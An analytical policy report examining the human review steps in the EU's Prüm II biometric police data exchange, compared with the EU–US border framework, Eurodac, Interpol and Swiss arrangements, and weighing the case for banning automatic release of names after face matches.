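A fingerprint search returns at most ten candidates per country, a third of the normal limit for faces. For DNA, by contrast, a country connecting to the router must compare every profile in its database with every profile in the other countries' databases, and then compare each new profile. Either country may then confirm a match and ask the other for core data, since a trace from one country's crime scene may match a trace or a suspect in the other.

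The DNA rules also require more review for weaker matches. Software compares loci, locations on the DNA where people tend to differ, and reports a match only if at least six agree. If eight or more agree, a qualified person only needs to confirm the match. If six or seven agree, the country that wants the core data must analyse the DNA further where possible. If it can't, its request must state whether an accredited forensic laboratory has verified the match.

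The EU has no similar rule for faces. A match between a blurred still and a 15-year-old photograph it barely resembles needs only one reviewer, as does a match between two sharp portraits taken a month apart. A comparable rule would be harder to write for faces because similarity scores from different algorithms have no common unit, whereas a count of matching loci means the same thing in every country. But the EU could have required a second reviewer whenever the probe image fell below a set resolution.

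Police can search police records by name and date of birth through another system, the European Police Record Index System (EPRIS), which countries can choose whether to join. EPRIS disguises names as strings of characters and returns a list of countries with possible matches. No qualified reviewer has to confirm these matches, but police must send a "reasoned" request for each one they want to follow up. In that respect, the rule is stricter than the one for faces, which requires police to describe the crime but not to explain why they think the two pictures show the same person.

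The EU allows some personal data to be exchanged automatically. Police can look up a number plate and get data about the car's owner without the two human decisions that apply to biometric matches. A full registration number identifies one vehicle, so no one has to sort through a list of possible matches.

### When Europol runs the search

Europol may search national databases with biometric data that it has received from countries outside the EU, including material from war zones. A qualified member of Europol's staff must confirm any match. Europol must then send the facts, the offence and the name of the country that supplied the data. An official in Poland, for example, can then consider whether the supplying government uses police cooperation to pursue its critics, although the regulation doesn't mention this reason.

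Poland has a stronger position when Europol asks than when Portugal does. Under the regulation, the requested country decides "whether" to return core data to Europol, and Europol needs that country's consent before it can use them.

Different rules apply in the reverse case, when Portugal's search matches a photograph that a non-EU country gave to Europol. The Commission's decision removes the duty to return core data, and Europol's regulation governs what happens next.

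### How the text changed

Under the 2008 rules, an expert confirmed a match before any personal data followed, and national law governed how countries shared that data, according to the European Commission's description of the system in EDRi's *Public consultation on strengthening the automated data exchange under the Prüm framework* (2021). The Commission wanted to make this sharing faster and more uniform. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on automated data exchange for police cooperation* (2021) would have given countries 24 hours to send core data after the requesting country confirmed a match.

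The proposal's preamble already ruled out fully automatic exchange of core data and called for "a certain degree" of human intervention. In the final text, a binding article requires a person to decide whether to release the data. The final text also requires a qualified reviewer, makes police describe the crime before they receive a name, and doubles the deadline to 48 hours.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, criticised the proposal in March 2022. He thought that police should be able to search faces and DNA only when investigating serious crimes, that the proposal was unclear about whose data they could search, and that the need to exchange police records was unproven. The final text meets some of these objections by limiting facial searches to suspects, convicted people and, where national law allows it, victims. But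 its one-year threshold for facial searches doesn't confine them to serious crime, DNA searches have no threshold, and the exchange of police records remains as a voluntary scheme.

Governments meanwhile pushed for more exchange. Biometric Update's *France pushes EU Council to formalize extension of police biometrics data sharing* describes a French redraft that added driving licence data and the comparison of whole DNA databases when they are first connected. Negotiators kept the DNA comparison but dropped the driving licence data.

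Some members of the European Parliament wanted a narrower law. An amendment by Clare Daly, an Irish member, reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Clare DALY related to 2021/0410(COD)*, would have removed facial images and police records from the preamble's list of data and limited biometric exchange to serious cross-border crime. EDRi's *Respecting fundamental rights in the cross border investigation of serious crimes* (2022) treated facial images as a new category of data with serious risks and called for legislators to reject their exchange entirely. Legislators kept the exchange of facial images in the law. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in November 2023, despite opposition from 15 civil society groups, and the regulation became law in spring 2024.

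The negotiations tightened control over names but kept the automatic exchange of photographs. EDRi's objection to sharing images of people who don't match applies as much to the final text as to the proposal.

### Rankings and confidence scores

The Supervisor commented on Prüm II again in January 2026, when the Commission was drafting the technical rules. According to HuffPost, citing a report by the French outlet BFM Tech, he raised three problems with the draft decision on the router. The draft used the term "re-matching" without defining it. It allowed very low scores for matches with latent fingerprints (the traces people leave on surfaces) without explaining how to set the minimum. It also didn't make clear whether the police running a search would receive additional data, such as the algorithm's confidence score.

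The Commission fixed the first problem in its final decision, which defines re-matching as the router's own comparison of the probe with the candidates from every country. This produces a single ranking. The step makes sense because a score from Poland's algorithm isn't comparable with one from Spain's.

The second problem remains, because the final decision sets a maximum number of fingerprint candidates but no minimum score. It is unclear whether the decision resolves the third. A list of facial candidates can contain only the images, their reference numbers and details that aren't personal data, such as a photograph's date and origin. This suggests that reviewers won't see a score, but the decision doesn't expressly exclude one.

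Hiding the score wouldn't remove its influence, because each country ranks its candidates by score before sending them. Dror and colleagues found that even fingerprint examiners tend to favour whichever print is at the top of a list. A Portuguese reviewer who opens a re-matched list will see the closest lookalike in Europe first. Portugal could shuffle the candidates before its reviewer sees them, and the decision doesn't appear to prevent this.

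The EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decision on the automated search* (2026) raise a similar question about police records. The Supervisor invited the Commission to specify how EPRIS would calculate the quality of a match and to define the system's "strict" and "tolerant" searches. A tolerant search probably allows for misspelt names.

Two months later he turned to Europol's planned searches of the Entry/Exit System, an EU database of travellers from outside the bloc. EDPS (2026) asked Europol to clarify whether biometric matches would come with a score, and recommended better documentation of the reasons for confirming a match. The same recommendation would improve Prüm II, which requires records of why police ran a search and when the request and reply were sent, but not of why the reviewer accepted a face. If a match turned out to be false, an investigator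 could easily find out who had asked for the search but might never learn what the reviewer had seen in the two pictures.

### Whether the router is running

The router had not yet been built in June 2026, when the Commission's decision described how eu-LISA would design, build and test it. According to *Fahrplan für Interoperabilität*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, the re-matching service will share a platform with the biometric matching service that the EU already operates for its border and migration databases.

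National systems also need work. Lithuania is upgrading its police fingerprint register, partly for Prüm exchanges, and has moved the completion date from September 2026 to December 2027, as Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology’s Lithuanian police fingerprint system passes first accuracy tests* reports. Meanwhile, police still compare DNA and fingerprints through the older direct links, and the Council of the EU (2026) continues to update its overview of which countries are connected. The Commission is already consulting on a version for non-EU partners, according to Biometric Update's *Europe seeks feedback on plan for sharing biometric data* (2026).

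There is therefore no evidence yet of how the human decisions work in practice. Once the router starts, it will count the confirmed matches that led to an exchange of core data and those that didn't. These figures will show how often countries withhold a name, but not how often a reviewer confirmed the wrong face, because the router has no data on who was really in the still.

### One reviewer or two

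Prüm II requires "at least one" qualified reviewer, while the AI Act will generally require two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A country that uses two reviewers satisfies both rules. However, the AI Act exempts police from the second check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government might argue that Prüm II does this by requiring only one reviewer, but the argument is weak because "at least one" sets a minimum and Prüm II contains no finding that two would be excessive. The EU also adopted the regulation three months before the AI Act, so the regulation can hardly have been intended as an exemption from a rule that wasn't yet law. A national parliament could still create an exemption explicitly.

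The official who releases the name doesn't count as the second reviewer. The AI Act requires both reviewers to verify the identification, but the Polish official may assess only whether the request is proportionate, without seeing the still.

The timing of the second check is also uncertain. The AI Act's rule applies before any "action or decision" based on the identification. Asking Poland for a man's name is probably such an action, so both Portuguese reviewers should look at the faces before the request goes out. Portugal could argue that no one has been identified until the name arrives, and that the second check can wait until officers want to approach him. But by then the Portuguese police would already have his name and criminal history on file.

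A second review would add little work in most cases. The second reviewer doesn't need to go through the whole list as the first does, only to see the candidate the first chose, perhaps mixed with a few others to conceal the choice. This stage also has no deadline, so urgency is rarely a good reason to skip the second review. The main drawback is lost leads, since requiring two reviewers to agree also discards more true matches.

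The extra protection seems worth more in an international search than in a domestic one. The software searches the photographs of up to 25 other countries and Europol for the closest faces, so a false match is likely to be a very good lookalike. The wrongly matched person may never have visited the country where the crime took place, and may have to prove that to police who work in another language.

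## What do other cross-border exchanges require after a match?

Prüm II requires two human decisions after a facial match, one by the police who ran the search and one by the authority that holds the photograph. Most other arrangements require only one of these decisions or involve a person at a different stage. The planned exchange between the EU and the United States would allow an automatic first reply. The EU's asylum database sends personal details with the match, which an expert checks afterwards. Interpol and the Swiss police have their own specialists compare the faces before investigators receive a result.

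### Border screening by the United States

The US Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of more than 40 countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa. In 2022 the US government added a condition that each of those countries must sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, which lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) check travellers against that country's databases. According to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, 24 of the EU's 27 members belong to the program, and the EU has never before given a non-EU country such broad access to Europeans' data for that country's border security.

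The EU has negotiated a framework agreement with the US that sets common rules. On 10 September 2026, the European Commission sent the text to the Council, where the member states' governments vote. According to Eunews' *United States* (2026), no data will move under the framework alone, because each member state must first sign its own agreement with the US government. Each state also chooses which databases to open. The rules work in both directions, so European authorities could query US systems too, according to Kimery's *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms* (2026).

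A search by a US officer would go roughly as follows:

1. While assessing an application or checking someone at the border, the officer finds reasons to believe that the person may pose "a serious and genuine risk to public security or public order".
2. The officer sends the person's details or fingerprints to a European country's database, which searches automatically.
3. If the database finds a match, the reply may include a photograph of the person's face.
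4. The officer may ask for more information, and a competent person must examine that request.
5. US officials decide whether to let the person in.

*Ταξίδι στις ΗΠΑ χωρίς βίζα για τους Κύπριους;*, a Greek-language To Thema Online article that draws on the European Parliament's research service, is the source for the fourth step. This step resembles the release decision in Prüm II but comes later. The Prüm II official decides before any name leaves the country. Under the US framework, the officer may start with the traveller's name, so the first reply already reveals that a particular police force has a file on an identified person.

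The final text of the agreement lets US officers search only with fingerprints and written details such as names, whereas an earlier draft would have allowed searches with a photograph, according to *Auch der EU-Datenschützer rügt geplantes Polizeiabkommen mit den USA*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. Excluding photo searches removes the risk that a search will pick out a lookalike from millions of photographs. A search by name can still find the wrong person, since many people share a name and some also share a date of birth. A photograph in the reply could help an officer who has the traveller at the desk notice the mistake, but by then the wrong person's photograph has already reached the United States.

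### When the match is right and the traveller is harmless

The person who examines the later request may matter most when the match is correct. In a hypothetical case, a German engineer lands in Boston, and her route makes a US officer suspicious. Her fingerprints are in INPOL, the German police's national information system, because she was once the victim of a burglary. The search correctly matches her fingerprints, and the officer learns that the German police have her on file. A fingerprint examiner could not correct the officer's impression, because the fingerprints are hers.

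The European Data Protection Supervisor raised this problem in an opinion published on 27 October 2026. According to the Netzpolitik article, he warned that an entry in a European police database must not count as grounds for further measures, since these databases often include witnesses and victims as well as suspects. The database Germany opens will probably be INPOL, which holds photographs of about 5.4 million people.

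In the engineer's case, an official in Germany could explain within minutes that she had been a victim. If the official refused to release the information or took a week to answer, she might be sent home. A human release decision protects people from unjustified disclosure, but it can also leave a foreign officer with a match and no explanation. This is less of a problem under Prüm II, because a criminal investigation can usually wait 48 hours, which is longer than a traveller can wait at a border desk.

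### What the Supervisor objected to

The Supervisor had not opposed the negotiations. In a September 2025 press release, he accepted border security as a legitimate aim but stressed that the exchange would seriously interfere with fundamental rights (EDPS, 2025). He criticized the finished text more sharply, and much of that criticism concerned the first, automatic stage.

He wanted US authorities to state at least what their suspicion relates to when they send a query. Without that, nobody in the European country can tell before the reply goes out whether the search is justified. The first request under Prüm II gives just as little information, but the police must supply the facts before they get a name, whereas the US officer may have the name from the start.

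The permitted reasons for a search are also broad. EU law has no single definition of "public order", which can cover minor regulatory offences as well as crimes, so the Supervisor asked for a narrow reading. The text also allows "trend analyses" of suspicious activity to justify a query. He warned that this could lead to dragnet searches that pick people out by patterns of behaviour, and so to unjustified unequal treatment. If a pattern is enough to start a search, the requirement to have "reasons to believe" something about the individual traveller limits the number of searches much less.

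National databases often contain copies of records from shared EU systems, and the Supervisor also wanted the agreement to rule out passing those copies on indirectly. He found it unclear which US bodies would oversee the exchange, since the United States has no data protection authorities that are independent in the way European ones are. Eunews reports that the text does require independent oversight, effective remedies in court, and a review at least once a year of how long each side keeps the data. These promises are useful, but a traveller whom US officers wrongly turned away would depend on a US body to enforce them.

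That body might have to deal with officers who trust software more than documents. DHS is the parent department of ICE, whose officials reportedly called a match from the agency's face-scanning app "definitive". The framework does not let US officers use a face image to search European databases. It is less clear how far its limits on the purposes for which data may be used would stop them from comparing a photograph they received with faces they scan later.

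### Automated decisions about the traveller

Even when a person reviews a request for data, software may still decide whether to admit the traveller. The EU wanted human oversight of that decision too, according to the Atlantic Council. However, Biometric Update's *DHS wants more than biometrics in US-EU data sharing agreement* describes a draft that did not explicitly ban border authorities from using algorithms to make decisions. According to CADE's *Draft EU–US data deal would allow biometric access and automated decisions*, a draft seen by the news site Euractiv allowed authorised exceptions to its rule that decisions with significant adverse effects should not rest solely on automated processing.

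That wording closely resembles Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive and has the same weakness, but here the consequences are harder to reverse. A traveller refused by an automated system may have no chance to speak to anyone before missing the trip. A European authority would also find it hard to establish whether a US officer had considered the case or only passed on the automated result.

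### The deadline

Countries without an agreement by the US government's deadline of 31 December 2026 risk losing visa-free travel. The timetable was tight from the beginning. The Council authorised negotiations on 16 December 2025, according to Riehle's *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* (2026), and talks began in January. The lead negotiators agreed in principle after a round on 27 March, according to the cover note to a revised draft for the national delegations (Council of the EU, *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America*, 2026). The Commission finished the negotiations on 23 July.

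Normally, the Council signs such an agreement and concludes it only after the European Parliament consents. The Commission has proposed applying this one provisionally as soon as both sides sign, with Parliament voting afterwards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026), member states can make their own agreements once the framework starts to apply. Some could therefore open their databases before Parliament votes.

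The rush matters because the national agreements will settle many details that affect travellers, such as which databases US officers can search. In Germany, the interior ministry told Netzpolitik only that the government was taking all the necessary steps, and the government declined to answer a member of parliament's questions about the talks.

### Opening Prüm-style exchange to other countries

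The Commission also wants EU police to be able to exchange biometric data with police outside the EU. It asked for public comments on a plan called Prüm International between 12 June and 7 August 2026, and intended to adopt a proposal in the last quarter of the year. Biometric Update reports that the plan would create a framework separate from Prüm II for automated exchange with "trusted non-EU partners". The Commission argues that the current bilateral agreements leave police with incompatible systems and people with uneven protection. It says cooperation is increasing with the UK, the Western Balkans, Ukraine, Moldova and Canada.

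"Automated exchange" could mean very different things here, since the EU uses the term for Prüm II even though a person must release the name. A proposal that copied Prüm II would keep both human decisions, but one that released names automatically after a match would give foreign police access that the EU has refused its own members.

Since leaving the EU, Britain has continued to exchange DNA and fingerprint data with EU countries under the 2020 trade and cooperation agreement. This precedent has a weaker rule for releasing personal details after a match, because it leaves the release to the law of the country that holds them. How much a person has to consider before releasing a name can therefore vary from one EU country to another.

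Foreign governments can also change after they have gained access. The Netherlands wants to be able to end the exchange after a "radical change of regime" in a partner country, including a candidate for EU membership, according to Euronews' *The Hague wants a kill switch for EU police data-sharing* (2026). The Commission's plan already includes a power to suspend or remove partners that fail to meet the conditions. The Dutch demand would cover a different situation, in which a new government meets every technical condition but uses searches to find its opponents abroad.

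The agreement with Britain shows that such a clause is possible. Either side may suspend police cooperation over serious and systemic failures to protect fundamental rights, and can end it faster than usual if the other side leaves the European Convention on Human Rights. Those conditions are easier to apply than "a radical change of regime", which governments could dispute for months.

Months would be too long if photographs were still being sent automatically. If a foreign partner could receive 780 candidates per search, the normal maximum under Prüm II, it could get up to 78,000 photographs from 100 searches, including repeats.

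Cutting off the partner would stop the next search but would not recover any of those photographs. Deciding case by case whether to release data works faster, because an official who distrusts a request can refuse it the same day. But this protects only names, and only if the official can recognise a pretext. A hostile government looking for a dissident could describe the person as a robber.

### Moldova's registry

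Moldova, a candidate for EU membership, plans to set up a national registry of facial images for police searches and Prüm II exchanges, Singal (2026) reports in *Moldova plans national facial image database for police searches, European data exchange*. The September 2026 draft would include human review and access controls.

Human review could mean comparing the faces after a Moldovan search, or deciding whether to release a name after another country's search. Prüm II requires both, and a rule requiring the face comparison would not also require a decision about releasing the name. The draft alone also can't give Moldova access to EU databases, because a non-EU country needs an agreement with the EU to get it.

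### Asylum and border databases

The exchanges described so far connect databases that belong to different countries. The EU also runs central databases on people from outside the bloc. In these, the authority that searches already shares the database with the authority that entered the record.

Eurodac, the database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants, has been able to process facial images as well as fingerprints since June 2026. Under the 2024 Eurodac Regulation, the system automatically sends the matching record to the country that ran the search. That record can include the person's name, nationality and date of birth. If the match rests on a face alone, a trained expert in that country must then check it.

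The expert therefore does not control the release of personal details, unlike the reviewer and the official in Prüm II. The check protects the applicant from the potentially serious consequences of a false match. A match may suggest that the applicant has already applied for asylum in another country, which may then have to take over the case. But the check can't protect a stranger whose record the system has wrongly sent. The EU evidently accepts this risk among asylum authorities that already share a database, but not among police forces that each keep their own.

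A second kind of human check will apply across several databases at once. The Multiple-Identity Detector is software that compares records in the EU's border, visa, asylum and police systems to find people who appear under more than one identity. eu-LISA, the agency that runs these systems, is still connecting Eurodac to it. Under two EU regulations from 2019, the detector gives each link between records a colour:

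- **White:** the records belong to one person, for example someone who changed their name when they married.
- **Yellow:** the records conflict, and an official has yet to look at them.
- **Green:** an official has concluded that the records belong to two different people.
- **Red:** an official has concluded that one person is using several identities without justification.

Suppose a Georgian visitor's fingerprints match those in an old visa file under another surname. The software creates a yellow link, and the authority that made the new record must investigate. If this happens at the border, the official should investigate within 12 hours where possible, and must let her explain. If she shows her marriage certificate, the official can turn the link white. Where the names and dates agree closely, the software creates a white link that no official has to confirm.

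This is a better setting for a human decision than most police searches, because the person concerned is present and can add information that a photograph lacks. The regulations also forbid legal consequences based solely on a red link. This resembles a corroboration rule, though it applies after an official has made a finding. The main weakness of the setting is time pressure, because an official with a queue of travellers and a 12-hour target may be more willing to accept the software's suggestion, as people in face-matching experiments were when they had only seconds to look.

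The EU plans similar checks for visas. Its revised visa system will automatically compare each application with the other databases, and the country responsible for the visa will have to examine any match by hand before deciding on the application.

### Interpol's reviewers and its AI agents

Interpol, the organisation through which police forces in almost every country share information, has its own trained officers review the candidates that its facial recognition system returns before police receive them, according to Biometric Update's *Interpol’s Biometric Hub reports more than 6,000 biometric matches*. Countries that supply data can restrict which other members see it, so they make much of the decision about release before any search.

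A central team has some advantages. The reviewers see many cases, they don't work for the detective who wants an identification, and a small police force doesn't need its own experts. But the country that receives the result has to trust a comparison it did not make. If its officers treat the Interpol result as settled, nobody who knows the case will have looked critically at the faces.

Interpol's system produced more than 6,000 matches from over 500,000 fingerprint and face searches in three years, or roughly one match for every 80 searches. This low rate would be expected if most of the people searched for are not in the database. The figure combines fingerprints with faces and counts only matches, so it can't show how many candidates reviewers rejected or how often reviewers were wrong.

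Interpol has also begun to automate work that comes before the review. *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* (Burt, 2026) describes an operation in which officers used AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision) and other scripts to collect data, check image quality and remove duplicates. The operation identified 126 terrorist suspects.

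Removing duplicate face records involves a biometric comparison, because the software has to decide that two pictures show the same person before it merges or deletes a record. If it is wrong, one person's photograph may end up under another person's name. A reviewer who later compares a still image with that photograph could correctly conclude that the faces match and yet send the police to the wrong person. Checking the final candidates would not reveal the mistake, so someone also needs to check at least a sample of the merged records. Automated quality checks carry less risk of a false accusation, since their usual mistake is to discard a usable picture.

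### A lead and never an identification in Switzerland

Switzerland plans to add facial comparison to its national fingerprint system in the first quarter of 2027. According to the *FAQ* from fedpol, the federal police office, a police force will submit a picture, and the system will check its quality and return a list of possible matches. Biometric specialists will then verify the list and report the result to the force that submitted the picture. The system will not scan crowds in real time, and its gallery will not include pictures from social media.

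fedpol treats even a verified match as an investigative lead and never as an identification. That is a stricter label than Prüm II uses, since a confirmed match there entitles the police to ask for a name. It also leaves the investigating force with the job of finding other evidence, as similar guidance in Britain and the United States does, though officers there have not always followed it.

The procedure does separate face comparison from investigation, which Prüm II can leave with one police force. The specialists who compare the faces work for the federal office, and the detective investigating the case works elsewhere. A specialist who knows little about the case is less likely to be swayed by a suspect's criminal record or by pressure to solve the crime. fedpol says the new system is also necessary for Prüm II, so the same specialists may eventually review candidates from abroad.

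### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What a match releases automatically | Who confirms the match | Who decides on further release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prüm II, faces | Photographs and reference numbers | At least one qualified reviewer in the requesting state | A person in the requested state |
| EU–US framework, September 2026 text | A reply that may include a photograph | No separate step reported | A competent person examines requests for more data |
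| Prüm International | For the legislation to settle | For the legislation to settle | For the legislation to settle |
| Moldova's draft registry | Intended for Prüm II exchange | Human review planned | Prüm II would require a person |
| Eurodac, faces | The matching record, which can include a name | A trained expert, after the record arrives | Nobody in the individual case |
| Multiple-Identity Detector | A link between records | An official, if the records conflict | Access rights set by law |
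| Interpol, faces | Candidates, to Interpol's own officers | Trained Interpol officers | Supplying countries can restrict access in advance |
| Switzerland, from 2027 | Candidates, to federal specialists | Biometric specialists | The specialists report to the force that asked |

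## Should automatic exchange after an image match be banned?

The European Commission's impact assessment for Prüm II called the exchange of data after a match "semi-automated", and the Commission never proposed releasing names without any human decision. The disagreement is mostly about how early a person must step in and whether that person's involvement is enough to justify the exchange.

### Four possible rules

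A ban on automatic exchange could cover the search, the photographs or the names. A country could also ban none of these and check for mistakes afterwards. That gives four possible rules:

- **No automatic search:** an official in the requested state reads each request before the computer searches the database.
- **No automatic return of images:** the computer searches, but an official looks at the results before any photograph goes abroad.
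- **No automatic release of names:** the computer searches and sends photographs, but an official decides whether to send a name.
- **Automatic release with later audit:** the name follows as soon as the police who ran the search confirm the match, and auditors examine some of the releases later.

The stricter rules include the later checks, so a country that has staff approve searches would also have staff decide whether to send a photograph or a name.

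Prüm II bans the automatic release of names after a biometric match. EDRi, the network of digital rights groups, wanted to ban the automatic return of fingerprints and DNA profiles as well. Under its 2022 plan, the computer would only notify the country holding the data of a match. An official there would then check that the record was accurate and the request legitimate before sending anything. EDRi wanted no exchange of facial images at all. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) allows the automatic release of a car owner's details to police who enter a full registration number.

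A broader version of automatic release would attach a name to every photograph on the candidate list, which is hard to defend because nearly everyone named would have nothing to do with the crime.

### A kidnapping and a shoplifting with the same score

In an invented example, police in Lille send out two stills on the same evening, one of a man who forced a nine-year-old girl into a car an hour ago and one of a man who stole two bottles of perfume last week. Both offences meet Prüm II's one-year threshold. Poland's software gives each still the same score against its closest custody photograph.

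| Rule | Kidnapping | Shoplifting |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic search | The search waits for an official in each country | Officials can refuse, so no photograph leaves |
| No automatic return of images | A Polish reviewer looks through the candidates before sending any | An official can refuse before any photograph leaves |
| No automatic release of names | Photographs arrive at once, and the name within 48 hours | Photographs arrive at once, but an official may withhold the name |
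| Automatic release with later audit | The name arrives once a French reviewer confirms the match | The name arrives just as fast, and an auditor may object months later |

Approving each search by hand protects the people in the database best, but it works poorly in the kidnapping case. The French police don't know which country holds the man's photograph, so they might need approval from 25 officials, some of whom would be off duty. Holding back only the photographs takes less time, although a reviewer would still have to be on duty. A Polish reviewer working at the pace of the Australian passport staff would need half an hour to check 30 candidates.

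Prüm II sets the same 48-hour limit for both names. Two days is far too long for the girl, although a Polish official who saw the request could release the name within minutes. The limit hardly matters for the perfume thief, because even if the official decides that the theft doesn't justify disclosing the name, as may well happen, France will already have up to 30 photographs from Poland.

The equal scores are also misleading. If a witness saw Polish number plates on the kidnapper's car, the kidnapper is more likely than the shoplifter to be in a Polish database, so his match is more likely to be right. An official who knows about the number plates can take them into account, but the software compares only the faces.

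### Arguments for a ban

A country that sends a name abroad has little control over what happens next. Under the regulation, if Poland finds that it has sent incorrect data, or data it should not have sent, it must tell France without undue delay. France then has 48 hours to correct or delete them. This works for a wrong date of birth, but after a false match, every detail on the record may be accurate even though the man it describes isn't the kidnapper. Polish officials would have no obvious way to notice the mistake, and the French police might find out only after arresting him.

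But requiring an official to approve the release may not stop the wrong name from being sent either, since under Prüm II the official may never see the still. EDRi cites a 2018 study for the European Parliament which found that police had falsely arrested several innocent people after poor-quality DNA matches through the older Prüm system, which didn't release names automatically. The study also blamed the police for failing to do supporting investigations. The difficulty of taking back a name once it has been sent therefore supports a human decision only if the official does something that could expose a false match, such as comparing the faces or checking whether the man was in prison that day. EDRi adds that the police who ran the search have an interest in finding a match, which is a good reason to have someone in the other country do the checking.

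The decision also serves to judge whether the offence justifies disclosure. EDRi objects that a country with weaker rules could search a German's data in a case where German law would not allow it. The consequences can be serious even for a minor offence. EDRi reports that "Mr H", in Lyon, was convicted of theft in 2019 solely on the basis of a face match from a list of 200 candidates, and that he was appealing in 2022.

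Governments could agree in advance on a list of offences that justify disclosure, and a computer could instantly check each request against it and treat everyone alike, but the same offence can cover very different facts. "Theft" includes stealing two bottles of perfume and stealing a museum's best painting. An official who reads that a "robbery" took place at a political demonstration might ask more questions. A human decision is useful even if people are poor at comparing faces, because the official is judging the request.

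Requiring a human decision also limits the volume of requests. If an official spends 15 minutes on each request, one person can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, and 1,000 requests a day would need about 31 people. That workload would give countries a reason to discourage trivial requests. With automatic release, each additional request takes almost no staff time.

A queue is a crude filter, though. Unless someone sorts the requests, it delays kidnapping cases along with shoplifting cases, and an official with 60 files to review may approve them all. An explicit limit would be fairer. Prüm II lets each country set a maximum number of facial searches per day, but that limit is meant to avoid overloading the computers, and a country can raise it at any time.

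EDRi doubts that more searching helps. It found no statistically significant correlation between the number of DNA searches that countries ran through Prüm in 2021 and the number of matches they got. This is weak evidence, because a comparison of about two dozen countries could easily miss a real relationship, and the number of matches also depends on what each database contains.

The remaining argument is that an official can be held responsible. A court can ask an official why they released a name, and the official can lose their job over a careless answer. But Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight shifts the blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the junior staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the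 software blamed the operators. The police chief, speaking on television, blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than facial recognition, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use a poorly tested technology.

The same could happen under Prüm II. An official in Warsaw doesn't choose the algorithm, the length of the candidate list or the quality of a still image from France. It is fair to hold that official responsible for ignoring a prison record, but not for a false match that nobody gave them the means to detect.

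### Arguments against a ban

The Commission's main concern was speed. When negotiators agreed on Prüm II in November 2023, it stressed that police must be able to exchange data "in a timely manner" (EU Reporter, *Commission welcomes political agreement on automated data exchange for police co-operation*). The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)784* (2021) had listed "efficient access to the actual data" behind a match among the law's aims.

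Most of that speed doesn't require automatic release. The router can search every database at once, and a deadline can stop requests from sitting unread for weeks. Automatic release would save the time an official takes to decide after a match is confirmed. That time matters in the kidnapping, but requiring a duty officer to answer emergencies within an hour would save most of it too. Staffing that post would be worth the cost if urgent matches are common, but nobody knows yet how common they will be.

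Review also takes staff time, though the release decision is probably a small part of that time. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 requests a year would take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Comparing the faces takes longer, because a single search can return 780 candidates. Releasing names automatically would not remove that work, since someone would still have to confirm the match first. The Commission expected a one-off saving of €32.9 million on connecting national databases to one another, but that saving doesn't depend on who releases the names.

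A more serious problem is that people reject true matches. If a Polish official and a French reviewer both had to confirm the kidnapper's face, and both performed like the untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues, they could discard the right match more than half the time. This is a strong objection to requiring a second face comparison in every case, but a weaker one to Prüm II's release decision, which concerns the request and can leave the face comparison to the French reviewer. In an emergency, reviewers could also forward several plausible candidates, because police looking for a missing child can follow more than one lead.

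Human review also shows innocent people's faces to more officials. A computer that sent only one name, after a match with an extremely high score, would expose fewer people than a reviewer who looks through hundreds of photographs. But the exposure depends on where the reviewer works. If a Polish reviewer goes through the 30 candidates and sends one to France, the other 29 photographs stay with the Polish police, who already hold them, whereas Prüm II sends all 30 to France. Exposure is therefore at least as strong an objection to Prüm II's automatic return of images as it is to human review.

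### Green's critique of human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful". Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security about flawed systems.

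He also describes how agencies can promote an algorithm and then play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result a mere "second opinion" for its staff to review. A police force could similarly praise its software's accuracy when it buys the system, then point to its reviewers when the software makes a mistake.

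Much of Green's evidence comes from decisions other than face matching. He cites studies in which American judges overrode risk scores, often to keep people in jail whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Those judges had to predict what someone would do, whereas a face reviewer can compare two pictures. Even the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues caught most false matches, so reviewing faces is of some use.

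Some of his evidence does concern faces, including a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. That system was much less accurate than the one London's police now use, but the finding shows that officers can trust a poor system too much even when nobody has told them to obey it.

Green's critique applies differently to the release decision, because the algorithm produces no score for whether a theft justifies disclosure, so the official has none to defer to. But Green also cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. An official who reads "confirmed match" at the top of a file may likewise think mainly about catching the man and too little about whether the request is proportionate. No one appears to have tested this with police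 requests.

Green explicitly rejects leaving governments to depend on algorithms alone, so his article does not support automatic release. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and provide evidence that any human review works. The agency must publish this justification, and it may not use the system until the public has reviewed and approved it.

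Under that standard, the EU would have to test reviewers on realistic candidate lists from several countries before it opened the router. Prüm II requires training in "the accurate review of matches", but short courses have a poor record of improving accuracy. Requiring training is also much weaker than requiring reviewers to show that they can do the job.

### Does the human step excuse the exchange?

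Some opponents of automatic exchange also distrust human confirmation, because it can make an exchange they consider unjustified look safe. EDRi called the review in the 2021 proposal "meaningless window-dressing", partly because the country holding the data had no formal opportunity to object.

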